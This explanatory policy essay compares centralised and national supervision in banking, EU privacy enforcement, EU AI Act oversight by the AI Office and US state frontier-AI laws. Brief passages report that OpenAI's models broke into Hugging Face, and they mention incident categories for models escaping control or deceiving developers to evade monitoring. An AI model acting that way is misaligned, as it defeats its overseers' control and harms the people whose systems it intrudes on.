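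The SSM left the rules unchanged, so researchers can study what happens when only the supervisor changes. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) does this using German loan records from 2008 to 2017. It covers 43 banks that calculate the riskiness of their loans with their own models, which supervisors check and can reject. The ECB took over supervision of 29, and the German authorities kept the other 14.

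They compared risk weights. A risk weight is the share of a loan that counts when a supervisor works out how much capital the bank needs. If a €1 million loan has a risk weight of 50% and the capital requirement is 10%, the bank needs €50,000 of capital for it. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two banks, one that moved to ECB supervision and one that did not. If the manufacturer's business gets worse, both banks should raise their risk weights. If only the bank that moved does so, the new supervisor is the likely cause.

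The banks that moved raised their risk weights on loans to the same firms by about 7 percentage points more than the others did. In the example, that adds about €7,000 to the capital needed. Losses on the loans did not change, so the loans had not become riskier. The effect rose to 8.4 points when Haselmann and colleagues excluded the less complex banks, whose supervisory teams still came mostly from the national authority. Among banks of similar size, those with a smaller share of local supervisors reported higher risk weights.

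Much of the change came from ending an advantage held by the larger German banks. Before 2014, they reported risk weights about 8 points lower than smaller banks did for loans to the same firm, although they lost slightly more on those loans. The difference disappeared under the ECB. If German supervisors had been protecting the local economy, they would be expected to go easy on troubled banks, but Haselmann and colleagues find no sign of this. They think instead that large banks had gained influence over their supervisors. This explanation differs from the American one, and the evidence for it is indirect. State examiners in the US were also more lenient towards larger banks, but Agarwal and colleagues note that big banks are harder to examine and employ more people, so this leniency doesn't by itself show which motive the examiners had.

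The ECB seems to have known less about the banks than the national supervisors did. Haselmann and colleagues measured how well each bank's model ranked borrowers by their chance of default, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. Banks that stayed with the national authorities improved from 0.52 to 0.58. The larger banks that moved to the ECB slipped from 0.63 to 0.61 but were still ahead, and their rankings got worse only for the safer loans. These scores test the banks' models, so they are only indirect evidence of what supervisors knew, but they suggest that central supervision treated banks more equally while losing some local detail.

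That drawback may depend on whether local supervisors want to help. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models a system in which a central agency makes the decisions but relies on local supervisors to gather the information. A local inspector who would rather keep a weak bank open, and who expects the central agency to act against it, has less reason to look for the weakness. In the published version, the result depends on how far apart the two supervisors' policies are. Centralisation leads to more inspection and less risk-taking by banks when the policies are close, and to the opposite when they are far apart. These results are theoretical and don't measure what the SSM's inspectors did.

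The ECB also started short of staff. Four months after it took over bank supervision, its supervisors asked for 117 more permanent posts. The coordinator was the only person from the ECB in several teams for smaller banks.

Stricter supervision of large banks moved some risk to smaller ones. Haselmann and colleagues report that the banks under the ECB cut lending to a given firm by about 10% more than other banks did. The cuts were deeper for riskier firms, and smaller banks took on more of that lending, along with almost all of the risky corporate bonds. Firms that had depended on the large banks had lower sales and employment. No such drop in lending had appeared under the American rotation, perhaps because a federal examiner was in charge for only a year or so at a time.

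Alves, Marques and Silva (2022) tested whether the SSM made banks safer overall by comparing its banks with similar banks in European countries outside the system. They found that banks under the ECB moved further from distress. The effect was strongest in countries where supervisors had more discretion, which fits the German finding that local discretion had favoured some banks. A more popular but weaker piece of evidence is that the core capital ratio of ECB-supervised banks rose from 11.1% at the end of 2013 to 16.0% at the end of 2024 (ECB, 2026). International capital rules also became stricter in those years, so the ECB can't take credit for the whole rise.

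The rule for choosing banks is worth copying in AI because it considers both size and importance to one country. A cut-off based only on the computation used to train a model would miss a modest system that most of one country's hospitals depend on. Risk moving to smaller firms is a bigger worry in AI than in banking, because a small bank is usually easier to wind up than a large one, while a small company with a dangerous model could do as much harm as a large company. Losing local knowledge should matter less when testing models than when checking how a hospital or bank uses them.

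### Privacy cases and the one-stop shop

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), leaves enforcement with national authorities but assigns a lead authority to each cross-border case. Under this "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the lead authority, which is the one in the country where it has its main establishment. The lead authority investigates, drafts a decision and shows it to the other authorities concerned, which may object (European Data Protection Board [EDPB], 2021). If they can't agree, the EDPB, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

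Ireland leads many of the largest cases because American technology companies often have their European headquarters there. In one such case, about children's data on Instagram, the authorities of Germany, Finland, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway objected to Ireland's draft decision, according to National Law Review. The board found further breaches and told Ireland to raise the fine. It had done the same in 2021, in a case about what WhatsApp told people about its use of their data. That fine rose from €50 million to €225 million, according to the data protection blog Legiscope.

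Formal disputes of this kind were rare at first. In August 2022 the board published its decision on a disagreement between France and Poland over a fine for the hotel group Accor, only the third dispute it had had to settle in three years (Air, 2022). On a single day in December 2022 it issued three more decisions, on Irish drafts about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Six of the board's first seven binding decisions concerned Irish drafts.

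Ireland handles more of the big, contested cases, which alone would produce more disputes. It may also go easy on companies that matter to its economy, as in the American pattern, but we can't separate the two explanations because privacy cases don't rotate between authorities as the bank examinations did. The number of formal disputes is also a poor measure of how much authorities disagree, because a lead authority can change its draft in negotiation before the board gets involved.

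Delay is easier to see than leniency. The decisions of December 2022 came from complaints that people in Belgium, Germany and Austria had made in 2018 through noyb, an Austrian privacy group. The board told the Irish authority to widen its investigations, and the Irish authority challenged this in court. The General Court decided *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* on 29 January 2025 and sided with the board, as Mondaq's *EU court affirms authority of EDPB* reports. More than six years after the complaints, the argument was still about how much the lead authority had to investigate.

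McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes the delays to differences in national procedure, which a new EU regulation aims to reduce. An authority that receives a cross-border complaint will have six weeks to pass it to the presumed lead authority, and the board can settle disputes over who leads, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* describes deadlines that run from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision. The regulation took effect on 1 January 2026 but covers only cases that start after 2 April 2027, so it will take some years to tell whether it works. In the negotiations, the European Parliament also wanted a shared electronic file that other authorities could use when they object to a draft, according to its *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*.

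Deadlines should help with slow procedure, but they do less to resolve real disagreements over the law. In 2026 Belgium, as lead authority, wanted to dismiss a complaint about cookie banners on the website of VRT, a Belgian public broadcaster, as an abuse of the right to complain. Austria, where noyb had lodged the complaint, objected. Belgium refused to change its draft and cited conflicting court rulings in the two countries, as PPC Land's *EDPB forces Belgian regulator to reconsider dismissed noyb cookie case* describes. The dispute was settled only by a binding decision on 28 May. The new rules keep the one-stop shop, so lead authorities will still make the first judgement.

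The one-stop shop is the closest of these cases to AI because it deals with some of the same companies and with digital services that reach every country at once. Its pace would be a problem for AI. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, the year of the complaints, and released ChatGPT five days before the board's decisions of December 2022. A provider would replace its model many times during an AI case of that length. The board corrected some weak drafts by overruling them, and an AI oversight system with a lead authority would need a similar power. It would also need a way to suspend a dangerous model while the authorities argue, because waiting for a final decision is riskier when a model helps people attack computer networks than when the case is about a consumer notice.

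### What it costs companies to answer to several agencies

Authorities at the same level of government can also overlap. In the US, both the securities regulator and the environmental regulator have a say over what companies disclose about climate change. *Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) sets out to measure how common such overlap is among federal agencies and what it costs. Its main source is the full text of the Federal Register, the official daily publication of US agencies' rules and notices, which it uses to identify the subjects each agency deals with. It then uses companies' annual reports to identify which of those subjects matter to each company. A company scores high if many different agencies deal with the subjects that concern it.

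The fragmentation score is supposed to capture the number of agencies regulating a company, separately from the amount of regulation. If two companies each face 100 pages of rules, but one company's pages all come from a single agency and the other's come from five, the second company has the higher score. Volkova's published data, which cover companies that file with the US securities regulator from 1995 on, include separate measures for the amount of regulation and the range of topics a company deals with. Without these measures, the score might just pick out large companies with many lines of business.

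Companies with higher scores had higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth. New firms were less likely to enter fragmented industries, and small firms were more likely to leave them. Part of the burden came from agencies asking for the same thing twice, but more came from agencies being inconsistent with one another. Drexel LeBow, the business school where Lowry works, says the pattern arises because companies have to hire more people to meet the additional requirements, which raises overheads.

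These are costs to companies, and the study does not set them against any benefits to the public. If a second agency catches a danger that the first missed, as the theory of redundancy predicts will sometimes happen, the benefit to the people who weren't hurt doesn't appear in the company's accounts. The bank examinations show both sides. Halving the federal visits lowered banks' overheads and slightly raised their profits, which would count as a clear improvement by the standards of the fragmentation study. But it also meant softer ratings and less capital, which measures of cost and profit would miss.

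The study is still relevant to AI, though more to product makers than to the largest developers. A frontier developer can afford staff to deal with a dozen authorities. A small firm that wants to sell a triage tool may have to satisfy a medical regulator, a privacy authority and an AI authority, and it may give up or never start if their requirements conflict. That would leave the market to large companies, and more products would depend on the same few suppliers.

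The size of the effect on AI companies is uncertain. The companies in the data mostly faced agencies with settled mandates and long-standing rules, so they could at least learn what each one wanted. AI companies face new authorities whose guidance is still changing, which could make inconsistency worse for a time. But rules still being drafted are easier to align than rules that are decades old. Kalmenovitz and colleagues recommend that policymakers require agencies to coordinate and write rules together. For AI, this could begin with a common definition of a serious incident and a single report that every authority accepts, which would reduce duplication while keeping every regulator.

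## The EU: one office for models, national authorities for most systems

Under the AI Act, the Commission supervises models wherever in the EU a provider has its office, while national authorities supervise most systems, each in its own market. No member state takes the lead as Ireland does in many GDPR cases. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 have moved more systems to the Commission.

### Why the Commission supervises models

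Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power over the rules on models. The Act mostly refers to the "AI Office", which is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, but under Article 3 every reference to the Office means the Commission (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up version of the amended Act).

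Recitals 161 and 162 of the Act give the reasons for the split. Recital 162 justifies central oversight of models as a way to pool expertise. Recital 161 aims to avoid overlapping powers over systems. If a company makes both a chatbot and the model behind it, a national authority examining the chatbot and the Commission examining the model would repeat much of each other's work. The recital therefore puts both under the AI Office and leaves all other systems to national authorities. Neither recital mentions the risk that a national authority will be lenient with a local company, although the banking and privacy cases suggest that this may be as good a reason to centralise.

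Every model provider has to document its model and have a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), but the Commission can also put a model below that threshold in this category, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Providers can contest the decision. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, expected court cases like those that Zalando and Amazon brought over their classification as very large online platforms. They warned that wealthy companies could use such cases to delay the stricter rules.

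The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to correct or withdraw it, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

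Article 2 limits centralised oversight by exempting research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A model can do damage during internal testing, and it is unclear how much the Commission or a national authority could do about it under the Act.

### Which systems the AI Office now supervises

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office power over a system only if the same provider had developed the system and its model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amends the article to also cover cases where the two providers belong to the same corporate group. Under the old wording, a company that trained its model in one subsidiary and sold its chatbot through another might have been able to argue that national authorities were in charge.

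The omnibus also gives the Office oversight of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission has designated these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, because they reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. The table shows the resulting division.

| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
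| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system from the company or group that built its model | AI Office, with the exceptions listed below |
| A system that is, or is built into, a very large platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system built on another company's model | National authorities |
| A deployer outside the provider's group, such as a hospital | National authorities |
| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

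Even when the model and the system come from the same group, national authorities keep:

- systems related to products that EU product law covers, such as medical devices and machinery
- safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply or road traffic
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice

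The exception for banks matters only for a bank that develops its own general-purpose model or belongs to a group that does. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on another company's model would not be under the AI Office even without the exception.

Which regulator supervises a product depends more on who made it than on how dangerous it is. Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. One is a large company that trained the underlying model itself, and the other is a start-up that licenses the same model. The AI Office will supervise the large company's product, while the start-up will answer to national authorities wherever it sells. If the model is biased against older applicants, both products may have the same fault, but different officials will look for it and may reach different conclusions. The arrangement makes use of the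 Office's existing knowledge of the large company and its model, but it does less to ensure equal treatment and may leave the start-up with more authorities to deal with.

ChatGPT falls under the Office for two reasons: OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The designation makes it subject to the DSA, which requires such services to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) reports that Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, argues that the DSA should be the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act for duties on the model. She sees the remaining gap as institutional and wants the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments.

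Part of that gap comes from the law itself. Both teams belong to the Commission, but according to the omnibus's preamble, officials may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The rule protects companies from having evidence they provided for one purpose used for another without their consent. It also means that teams within the same institution can't always share what they know.

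### How a complaint reaches the AI Office

Suppose a chatbot that runs on its provider's own model turns photographs of real people into realistic nude images. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that foreseeably do this without the subjects' consent and lack reasonable safeguards against it, even if the provider did not intend it. Several women in Spain find such images of themselves and complain to the Spanish market surveillance authority.

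The Spanish authority can't open a case against the provider, because only the Office has that power. But it can ask the Office to act if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement. The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions allegedly broken and explain the suspicion. It goes through Spain's single point of contact, the national office that deals with the Commission and other member states on AI Act matters. Germany also has one office for all such contact, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*.

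Identifying a provision is easy here because the Act bans the images outright. It would be harder if a chatbot gave poor health advice. A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so its advice may not break any rule on systems, even if it harms many people. The Spanish authority might have to argue instead that the provider had neglected its duties on the underlying model.

The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months. It can decline if it gives its reasons, and Article 75 gives the Spanish authority no way to make it act. The women can also complain to the Office directly. Spanish prosecutors can meanwhile pursue whoever made the images, because the ban leaves criminal law in place.

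If the Office takes the case, it can start with a simple request for information. The company does not have to answer, but any answer it gives must be correct. The Office can require an answer by issuing a binding decision, which the company can challenge in the Court of Justice. The Office can also order the company to explain its system and keep relevant records.

Officials can also inspect the company remotely or on site. After informing the national authority of the country concerned, they may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, that authority has to help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a warrant, a local judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether it is needed or demand the Office's file. Officials can enter premises only in the EU. Many of the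 engineers who could explain a frontier model work in the United States or China, so orders for remote access will probably matter more than visits.

The company can try to end the case by offering commitments, for example to add a filter that blocks nude images of real people. The Office can make these binding and close the case, but it can reopen the case if the facts change or if the company breaks its commitments or turns out to have supplied misleading information.

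Otherwise the Office sends the company its preliminary findings, hears its defence and decides. For a banned practice such as this one, the maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. For most other infringements it is 3% or €15 million, the same as for models. The Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase fines, which go to the EU budget.

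The Spanish authority receives updates on major developments and the outcome, without confidential information. The four-month limit applies only to the Office's first reply, and Articles 75a to 75d set no deadline for finishing an investigation. The Office's powers have a five-year limitation period, but for a continuing infringement it starts only when the infringement stops. The lack of a deadline is surprising because the EU has just added deadlines to GDPR cases to deal with delays of several years.

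Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider under the Office's supervision must report a serious incident involving a high-risk system to the Office instead of a national authority. The Office then promptly passes the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. If the representative is in Dublin and the incident happens in Madrid, only the Irish authority is sure to hear from the Office. Spanish officials could talk to the victims and visit the place where the system failed, but they may have to find out about the incident in other ways.

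### Staff and the first requests to providers

All of this depends on a small team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the unit responsible for using the new powers over models had 36 people. By late September the Office's AI safety unit had about 40, according to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises. The difference may be only rounding, so it isn't good evidence of growth. Both figures leave out the Office's other staff, who work on subjects such as innovation. Still, the ECB's bank supervisors requested about three times as many extra posts in their first months as this unit has staff.

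In 2024 Novelli and colleagues noted that the Act required member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff but had no such requirement for the AI Office. They expected recruitment to be hard because the Office competes for experts with some of the world's best-funded companies. The omnibus adds a duty to give the Office adequate resources, but it sets no amount and leaves that to the EU's normal budget procedure. The Office may also recover the cost of a case from a company that broke the rules, but only after it has found the staff to investigate and has established an infringement.

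The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision was very cooperative before August. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready, to have appointed a representative and to have either signed the EU's code of practice for models or found another way to meet its requirements. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their extra duties.

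The Office has also opened a complaint tool for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The medical software firm with the faulty triage tool could use this last channel if it suspects that its supplier has withheld information about the model's weaknesses. The Office has the power to examine the model.

Requests for information still depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose and how accurately. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Gao reports. In November 2026 the Future Society and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power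 and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Since August the Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, which could lead to formal investigations. How the Commission checks their answers will be a better measure of the Office's capacity than the number of letters it sends.

### National authorities are late

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the rules on systems. Each must have at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess some high-risk products. A country that fails to name a market surveillance authority may face an infringement procedure, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

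Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of single points of contact still covered only eight of the 27 countries. By 17 June nine countries had designated both kinds of authority, 12 had partly done so and six had designated none, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. The first figure counts contact points and the second counts authorities, so they don't show that only one country caught up between March and June. By either count, about a third of the countries were fully prepared many months after the deadline.

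CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, a law firm's account of an official list of national authorities, seems to contradict them with a much larger number. But most of the 2,000 are probably existing product inspectorates, including regional ones, which may have been on such a list long before they had anyone who could examine an AI system. The number of authorities is therefore weak evidence of their readiness.

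Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland had named some 15 authorities and announced that it was among the few member states fully prepared to enforce the rules. Dividing the work this way lets each regulator use its knowledge of its own industry, but someone has to make sure that one authority's findings reach the others.

The delays have also affected countries that prepared on time. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring should have applied from 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for every country. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the EU give the late creation of national authorities as one reason, along with late technical standards. This resembles a weakest-link problem, though the weakest countries helped delay the rules rather than lowering the quality of enforcement.

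The gap in national capacity matters less for ChatGPT, which the AI Office supervises across the EU, than for the start-up's recruitment software. It could also hamper the Office, which still needs national authorities to pass on complaints and help with inspections.

### The dispute over centralising

The Commission proposed wider powers for the AI Office in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. According to the proposal's preamble, supervision will be more coherent and effective if the Office that oversees a model also oversees the products its maker builds on it. The Commission already enforces the DSA for large platforms, so without the change national authorities would be overseeing services that it already supervises.

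The argument is persuasive for a chatbot that works in much the same way in every member state, but weaker for a specialised product that a model company sells mainly in one country, where local officials may know more about the customers and the harm. There was also little record of national enforcement when the EU made the change, so the case rested on the reach of these systems and on expectations about national authorities, with little evidence that those authorities had handled similar cases badly.

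The list of exceptions is the clearest sign of resistance. The Commission's draft left national authorities in charge only of systems related to products under EU product law. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states added policing, borders, courts, critical infrastructure and banks. Governments guard their powers in some of these fields and specialised supervisors already exist in others, so the exceptions may reflect concerns about both sovereignty and expertise. The final law also bars the Office from using a more general power in EU product law to avoid the conditions that Articles 75a to 75d set on its investigative powers.

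Opposition in Parliament is harder to interpret. Two right-wing groups proposed amendments to the committees' compromise, 11 from the European Conservatives and Reformists and three from the Patriots for Europe (Council of the EU, 2026). But the omnibus also covered many other subjects, from training staff in AI to banning nude images, so a vote against it wasn't necessarily a vote against the AI Office.

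Other members of Parliament want the Office to do more. Benifei called on it to use its powers more actively. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative and ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was not at the level he would like. A legislator can want tougher action against model providers and still want national police to stay under national supervision.

Novelli and colleagues ask whether the Office should be part of the Commission at all. They compare putting AI enforcement inside the Commission, giving it to a separate agency, and combining a Commission department with one or more agencies. They think the combination would be the most robust. The EU put the Office inside the Commission, which keeps supervision close to the people who make policy and enforce other digital laws. It also exposes the Office to the Commission's political priorities and confidentiality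 rules, which can make it harder for outsiders to see why officials reached a decision.

A separate agency like the European Medicines Agency would have its own legal identity and more freedom from the Commission's politics. It might also drift away from the Commission's aims or become isolated from other EU bodies. Novelli and colleagues foresee that it could limit its workload by declaring that only "pure AI" falls within its remit. One remedy they suggest is to keep a unit inside the Commission that partly duplicates the agency's work, so that the Commission has enough expertise to check it. Landau made the same argument for redundancy in government generally.

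Novelli and colleagues are less tolerant of overlap among the bodies that only give advice. They would merge the Act's advisory forum of companies, civil society groups and academics with its scientific panel of independent experts, because the two have similar membership and tasks, and the panel's advice reaches the board of national representatives only indirectly. If a merger proved impossible, they would at least have the two report jointly. However, a good reason to keep them apart is that the panel can raise an alert about a dangerous model, and its independence would be harder to defend if companies sat in the same body. The forum and panel remain separate, and in November 2026 their leaders discussed with the board how to work together better, according to Uuk.

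The more important weakness for the division of powers is that the European AI Board can't overrule a national authority, whereas the EDPB can do so in privacy cases. Every member state has a seat on the AI Board, but it can only advise and coordinate. Novelli and colleagues fear that some countries will interpret the Act in their own way and nobody will correct them. They are especially worried about facial recognition and similar surveillance in countries where democracy is declining.

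The Act has another way to settle some disputes. Under Articles 79 and 81, an authority that acts against a product in its own market must tell the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other states must follow it. If someone objects, the Commission decides. Because every national authority can act in its own market, a lenient regulator in a company's home country cannot hold up the others the way a lead authority can under the GDPR.

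This works for software that a company sells in many countries, since one strict authority can start the procedure, but it does much less when a government misuses a surveillance system at home. The only authority that can act belongs to the same state, and if it does nothing, the Commission has no measure to review. The Commission could take the country to court for failing to enforce EU law, but court proceedings are slow and offer little immediate protection to people at a protest. The exception for systems that police forces provide keeps such cases at national level even when the police have built their own model.

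Novelli and colleagues again prefer a mixture at the national level. They favour a competence centre, a team of lawyers and computer scientists who would work inside an existing authority and could join other authorities on particular cases. A new AI agency could hire the right specialists but would take time to set up and might know too little about individual industries. An existing regulator has staff and experience but may consider AI only in terms of its own field. They suggest Germany's banking supervisor or network regulator as possible hosts. A competence centre seems a sensible answer to a shortage of experts, but a small country may still struggle to staff one good team.

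They are also concerned about the independence of notified bodies, which earn their fees from the companies they assess. Companies might also look for the most lenient body in Europe. The omnibus addresses part of this by making the Commission responsible for any required outside assessment of high-risk systems under the AI Office. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which it can replace if the work is poor. The provider still pays that body directly, so the financial tie remains.

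The detailed procedure is also open to dispute. The Commission is writing separate rules for cases about models and cases about systems. It put its draft for models out for comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology and publishes Uuk's newsletter, welcomed the legal certainty the draft would bring.

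The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, published on 19 November 2026, also mostly supports the rules for systems. It backs the safeguards for companies' access to the Office's case file and the rules on limitation periods, but asks for equal treatment on time limits and stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information.

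The request about third parties could affect whether small firms report their model suppliers. An accused company has a right to see the evidence against it, and the omnibus protects the business secrets of others in the file. But a small firm that reports its supplier may worry more about being identified than about its secrets, because the supplier could end the contract on which its product depends. Officials in Brussels can't see how a model behaves in every hospital and office, so without reports from such firms, the Office may not learn where a model it has power over is failing.

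## The United States: federal and state rules for frontier developers

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's rules on models, but three states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) into law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Only California's law is in force; the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

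### What the three state laws have in common

The state laws cover the same companies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so some models that trigger extra duties in the EU fall outside the state laws. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

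The laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The weakness behind the faulty triage tool would not qualify, even if it harmed hundreds of patients in different hospitals.

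A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and responds to incidents. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they give the reason and keep an unredacted copy for five years.

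The framework must cover models the company uses only internally. Large developers must also send the state a summary of how they assess the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Here the states go further than the EU's AI Act, which exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market.

The states set no safety standard of their own. Each company writes its own framework and breaks the law if it doesn't follow it, so a company that promises little can easily comply. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework describes its practices briefly and in general terms but still meets California's requirements.

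### How far they diverge

The table compares where the three states' rules differ. It uses the California text, the reporting rule in the New York Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the engrossed bill, from before the governor signed it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
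|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
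| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

These differences create little conflict. A company that reports within 72 hours also meets the 15-day deadline, and passing an Illinois audit breaks no rule in California. Frontier developers mostly face duplication, and may have to send three offices separate reports on the same incident. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found duplication less costly than inconsistency.

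Each state can also reduce the duplication by designating a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows the designated rule then satisfies the state's. New York would still require a copy of the report, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it came with equivalent outside audits.

All three laws share a more serious weakness in how they define a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over the model, counts only if someone dies or is injured. The other qualifying incidents are harm on a catastrophic scale and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test and in a way that increases catastrophic risk. If thieves copied a frontier model and had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer might not have to report the theft, and officials would then get no warning when it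 would be most useful.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large", while the EU can fine model providers up to 3% of their revenue. The main penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under those clauses if it fails to.

New York's law was originally stricter than California's. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, a report from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's by cutting both maximum fines by 90% and adopting California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with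 California Law* explains.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws form a patchwork. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, stresses the 72-hour deadline and calls New York's law another unique state standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) sees the three laws as essentially a national framework. The laws' definitions and main duties support the second view, and a developer can comply with all three by meeting the strictest rule on each point. That could change if one state required something that another forbade, or if a state set technical standards for training.

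Illinois has added the most. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that large developers must hire an independent auditor from January 2028. The engrossed bill requires an audit every year, bars the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits making the auditor's pay depend on the result. The company must also publish the auditor's report with redactions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state has reserved AI regulation to itself, so Chicago cannot add its own rules. California likewise overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Both states override local rules even though they object to the federal government overriding state laws, but cities have less reason than states to employ people who understand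 frontier models.

Bullock expects the Illinois audits to weaken over time because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors who want more work will compete to cause the least trouble, as critics fear Europe's notified bodies will. A regulator could counter this with detailed audit rules and revocable licences, but SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to write such rules. The offices that receive incident reports in California and Illinois specialise in emergencies, and New York's is part of a financial regulator, so all three would have to acquire expertise in AI.

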